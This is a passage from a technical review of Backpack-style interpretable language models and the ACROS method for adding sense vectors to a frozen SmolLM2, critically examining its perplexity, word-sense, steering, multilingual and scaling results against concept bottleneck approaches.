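Their formula also differs from that of Hewitt and colleagues, which sums the senses of all the tokens so far. By the bound derived earlier, a Backpack with 32 senses could reach all 960 dimensions once a text contains 31 different tokens. It's unclear which formula Cruz and Aji used for their conversions. If they used their own, the converted models were more restricted than real Backpacks, and their failure is weaker evidence about the original design.

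Variance is also an imperfect guide to what matters for prediction, because a direction along which the states hardly vary could still determine which of two rare words the model predicts. A more direct test would keep only the top 32 directions of each final state in the original SmolLM2 and measure the model's perplexity. If perplexity stayed near 25, the explanation would be wrong. Cruz and Aji don't report such a test.

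### Why training from scratch works better

The converted models did much worse than Backpacks trained from scratch. At 350 million parameters, the Backpack that Skianis and colleagues trained had a perplexity 14% higher than a transformer of the same size. The converted models had perplexities 8 to 14 times that of the original transformer, or more than 30 times with only 8 senses. Skianis and colleagues also estimate that the linear last step accounts for only about 18% of the gap at 70 million parameters. So a weighted sum of fixed vectors can predict text reasonably well, but it is hard to convert a trained transformer into that form.

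One likely reason is that a Backpack trained from scratch learns its embeddings, sense vectors and weights together, so training can give each word the vectors that later predictions will need. SmolLM2's training did not require this, because its feed-forward layers can add information to the final state that no word in the text supplies, such as "Buenos Aires" in a question about the capital of Messi's country. A conversion has to redistribute all of this information among the sense vectors and the weights.

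The conversions may also have needed more training, since Backpacks converge slowly. Cruz and Aji don't say how many tokens they used for the conversions. The frozen run with 32 senses took 127 GPU-hours, about as many as another of their models, which was trained on 10.5 billion tokens, a fifth of the number used in 2023. Nobody has shown that longer training would make a conversion work, but these runs don't rule it out.

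### ACROS

Cruz and Aji's own solution is to keep the transformer's final state and add senses to it. They call the method ACROS (Architecture-agnostic Residual Induction of Sense Representations). As in a Backpack, a sense network makes the sense vectors, here 32 for each token, and a small layer computes their weights, in this case from the final states of the frozen transformer. Let B be the transformer's final state at some position, and M the weighted sum of sense vectors that a Backpack would use for its prediction there. The new model computes

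H = B + gM

and turns H into logits with the original output matrix. The gate g is a single learned number that applies to all tokens and senses. It starts at zero, so before training the model's predictions are identical to the original's.

The added parts have 131 million parameters, more than a third as many as SmolLM2 itself. Only they and the gate learn. The training loss, with the published settings filled in, is

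total = 0.5 × next-token loss + 2 × KL divergence from the original model + 0.005 × similarity penalty

To compute the divergence, Cruz and Aji divide both models' logits by 2 before applying softmax, which gives unlikely tokens more influence. The similarity penalty is the average squared cosine between a token's sense vectors, and it discourages them from all pointing the same way.

This loss does little to make the model use its senses. The divergence from the original model is already zero when the gate is zero, so that term can only keep the gate closed. Only the next-token loss can push the gate open, and only as far as the senses improve the original model's already good predictions.

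After 10.5 billion tokens, the gate had reached −0.051. By Cruz and Aji's measure, the senses contributed only about 1.7% as much as the original path. The gate's negative sign doesn't affect accuracy and may well be an accident of the random starting vectors. But it means that a sense lowers the logits of tokens that score high on its vector, so anyone interpreting the senses has to reverse the word lists.

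ACROS has a perplexity of 25.09, practically the same as the original model's 25.1, and ranks the right fact first 31.8% of the time, compared with 31.6% for the original. Matching the original's performance is an advantage over conversion, but the design makes it almost inevitable, because a model that didn't use its senses would score just as well. One therefore needs other evidence that the senses are useful.

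On WordSim-353, the best ACROS sense has a correlation of 0.487 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.139 for the frozen conversion. That is still far below the 0.749 of sense 12 in the 2023 Backpack. It is also close to the 0.475 that Skianis and colleagues got from an attention head of a small transformer without training any senses, though the models differ.

### Telling word meanings apart

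Cruz and Aji also tested whether ACROS can identify which meaning a word has in a sentence. For "bank" in "the bank approved the loan", they run the model on the sentence and on each candidate definition, such as "bank: a financial institution". They record how strongly each of the 32 senses is active for the word in the sentence and for each definition, then pick the definition with the most similar activations. The test has 7,253 words, and the model never trained on labelled meanings.

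| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Best supervised system listed | 79.0 |
| Always the first meaning in the WordNet dictionary | 65.2 |
| ACROS activations | 64.95 |
| SmolLM2's ordinary internal states | 63.75 |
| SmolLM2's probability for each definition | 56.24 |

F1 here equals the percentage of correct answers, because the methods answer every question. ACROS scores slightly higher than the same transformer's ordinary states, using 32 numbers instead of 960. But most of the information was already in the transformer, as Cruz and Aji say. Sense vectors depend only on the token, so any information that distinguishes two uses of "bank" must reach the activations through the weights, which come from the frozen network.

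The scores for ACROS and the ordinary states differ by 87 words, and Cruz and Aji report a p-value of 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. Their test depends only on the words where one method is right and the other wrong, and these figures imply that there were only about 200 of them. The methods were both right or both wrong on the other 7,000 or so words, which is worrying. This much overlap would be surprising if the two methods chose meanings from the context independently, but not if both usually picked the first meaning in the dictionary, for instance because the activations for all the definitions were nearly identical. All the ACROS models score between 64.2 and 65.0, just under the score for always picking the first meaning. Reporting how often they pick it would show whether this explanation is right.

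### Steering towards substitutes

The steering test mentioned earlier multiplies one sense of a word by 1.2 to make the substitutes people suggested for that word more likely. For example, after a sentence about a reporter filing an article, the prompt continues "A context-appropriate substitute for article is", and the edit should favour words such as "story" and "piece".

If one chooses the sense with knowledge of the human answers, this works every time, but chance alone could explain that. If each of the 32 senses had an even chance of helping, the probability that none would help is about one in four billion. The 90% success rate for senses chosen using the model's own top predictions is better evidence that the senses are usable. But the effects are very small. Even the best sense raises the log probability of the substitutes by only 0.0016 on average, which would take a probability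 of 10% to 10.016%.

Cruz and Aji emphasise that the sense edit hardly disturbs the rest of the prediction. They also used the human answers to find the best single number to change in SmolLM2's ordinary hidden state. Changing that number moved the substitutes 6.2 times as far as the sense edit did but caused 31 times the KL divergence, which they take as a sign that the senses are more precise.

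But the two edits differ in size, and KL divergence doesn't grow in proportion to size. For a small edit scaled by a factor t, it is approximately

KL ≈ ½ t² × (variance of the logit changes)

where the variance weights each token by its probability. The effect on the substitutes grows in proportion to t, so halving an edit halves its benefit but quarters its divergence. Scaling down the ordinary edit until both have the same effect gives the last row of this table:

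| Edit | Change in log probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 senses | +0.00164 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Best number in the hidden state | +0.01024 | 177 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Best number in the hidden state, scaled down (calculated) | +0.00164 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

For the same effect, the ordinary edit does slightly less damage. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over all the cases, but it gives no evidence that the senses are more precise. They could still be more convenient, because choosing among 32 senses is easier than choosing among 960 numbers and a sign for each. Cruz and Aji didn't test how well one can choose the right number without the human answers.

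### Other languages

SENSIA, which adapts an English model with translated sentences, can also use ACROS senses instead of a Backpack's. After adaptation to Estonian, Indonesian, Swahili and Turkish, ACROS ranked the right translation first 98.8% of the time, up from 0.9%. Average perplexity in the new languages fell from 107.7 to 7.9. The frozen conversion reached only 79.3 after the same kind of adaptation.

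The table shows average accuracy on the multiple-choice tests described earlier. Random guessing would score 50% on the first two tests and 25% on Belebele. Qwen2 0.5B is a multilingual transformer of similar size.

| Model | XCOPA | XStoryCloze | Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, not adapted | 52.0% | 49.2% | 23.9% |
| Frozen conversion, adapted | 53.0% | 48.5% | 24.2% |
| ACROS, adapted | 55.8% | 54.2% | 23.1% |
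| Qwen2 0.5B | 53.2% | 51.9% | 29.9% |

ACROS improves on the first two tests and remains at chance on reading comprehension. The comparison doesn't show that the senses are responsible, because the ordinary SmolLM2 never trained on the new languages. Testing that would require the controls that Cruz and colleagues had used for SENSIA, finetuning and dense alignment. Most of the improvement in perplexity probably comes from the transformer. It can't have stayed frozen, because the model learns to predict the new language in the second half of the adaptation, while the sense network and the layer that computes its weights are fixed.

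### Other transformers and a larger one

The method also works on transformers other than SmolLM2. Cruz and Aji applied it with the same settings to two models with different internal designs, Pythia-410M and OPT-350M. Perplexity fell by 0.35 in Pythia and 0.62 in OPT. Their scores for word meanings were 64.99 and 64.46, and steering with a sense chosen from the model's own predictions worked 81% and 85% of the time, though the steering effects were smaller than in SmolLM2.

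Model size is a bigger problem. When Cruz and Aji added senses to the 1.7-billion-parameter version of SmolLM2, the gate opened only to −0.018. The best sense's correlation on WordSim-353 fell from 0.487 to 0.328, and the steering effect roughly halved. A similarity penalty ten times as strong made the senses more distinct but didn't restore the correlation or the score for word meanings.

Cruz and Aji attribute the decline to better transformers leaving less for the senses to improve. This fits the loss, which rewards the senses only for correcting the original model's mistakes. It also suggests that the method would do worse still on the much larger models people use. They propose adding a reward for opening the gate, but haven't tried it. They ran each experiment only once and didn't search for better settings, so some of the decline could be avoidable.

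### What an edit can no longer reach

ACROS keeps part of the Backpack's guarantee. The original path and the sense weights don't depend on the sense vectors, the weights are never negative, and the gate is a fixed number. Changing a sense vector of "nurse" therefore shifts the logits in the same direction in every text, by an amount one can calculate exactly.

But the senses in ACROS don't determine the whole prediction, as they do in a Backpack, where every preference for "she" over "he" has to come from some sense vector in the text. The original path in ACROS can make "she" more likely than "he" after "nurse" even if the senses contribute nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this path contributes 1.4 to the log-odds of "she" against "he", and all 32 senses of "nurse" together contribute 0.05. Deleting all the senses then lowers the log-odds by only 0.05, which takes the odds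 from 4.3 to 4.1. In the worked example of a Backpack, deleting one sense with a weight of 0.9 lowered the log-odds by 1.8.

One could instead edit a sense to counteract the original path. With a gate of −0.05 and a sense weight of 0.5, cancelling the 1.4 means changing the sense's she/he score difference by 1.4 / (0.05 × 0.5) = 56. Such a large change is possible, and the direction of its effect is still predictable. But the right amount depends on the sentence. If the original path contributes only 0.6 in another sentence where the sense has the same weight, the same change overshoots and the model favours "he" by 0.8.

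Used this way, ACROS resembles the correction that Hewitt and colleagues took from an edited Backpack and added to GPT-J. But Cruz and Aji don't try using ACROS to remove a gender bias or change a fact, so it's unknown whether its weights, which come from training a path the model barely uses, are suitable for such edits.

### Making a model rely on its interpretable part

Concept bottleneck models face the same trade-off. These models first predict concepts that people can name, such as "beard" or "grey hair" for a photograph, and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. Accuracy suffers if the list of concepts is incomplete, so many versions add a side channel that carries other information directly to the answer. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measured how often the answer stays the same when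 the side channel no longer depends on the input. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even in a task where the concepts were sufficient. Penalising this reliance made the models respond better when a person corrected a concept, but somewhat reduced accuracy where the concepts were incomplete.

ACROS is an extreme case because its side channel is a complete language model that already works. The equivalent measurement would be how well the senses predict text alone. Cruz and Aji don't report this, but the predictions would probably be poor because the senses were never trained to predict text by themselves.

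Other work offers ways to weaken a side channel. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) randomly switches off parts of it during training, at a rate that controls how much the model relies on its concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) trains the equivalent part of a language model to discard information that would reveal the concepts, so that steering a concept has more effect. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead models how the concepts and the side channel vary together, so that editing a concept also changes the side channel. Keeping the original path frozen and separate from the senses preserves its accuracy but rules out all three methods.

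A compromise would be to start from ACROS and shrink the original path gradually during training:

H = (1 − s)B + gM

With s = 0 this is ACROS, and with s = 1 it is a Backpack. Plotting perplexity against s would show how much accuracy the model loses with each step towards the full guarantee, and whether a gradual conversion works better than an abrupt one. Nobody appears to have tried this.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that requires training from scratch. Its 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, learned from the start to route its predictions through named concepts. Its logits, like a Backpack's, can be divided exactly into separate contributions. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. In smaller experiments,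 the performance penalty from using concepts stayed roughly constant as compute grew, and larger models relied more on the concepts and less on the unexplained remainder. ACROS showed the opposite trend, which suggests that it matters whether the interpretable part is present while the rest of the model is learning.

However, Steerling-8B doesn't offer a Backpack's control over individual words, because its concepts belong to the model as a whole. A person can turn a concept down wherever it is active, but there is no vector for "nurse" that can be changed without also changing "doctor".
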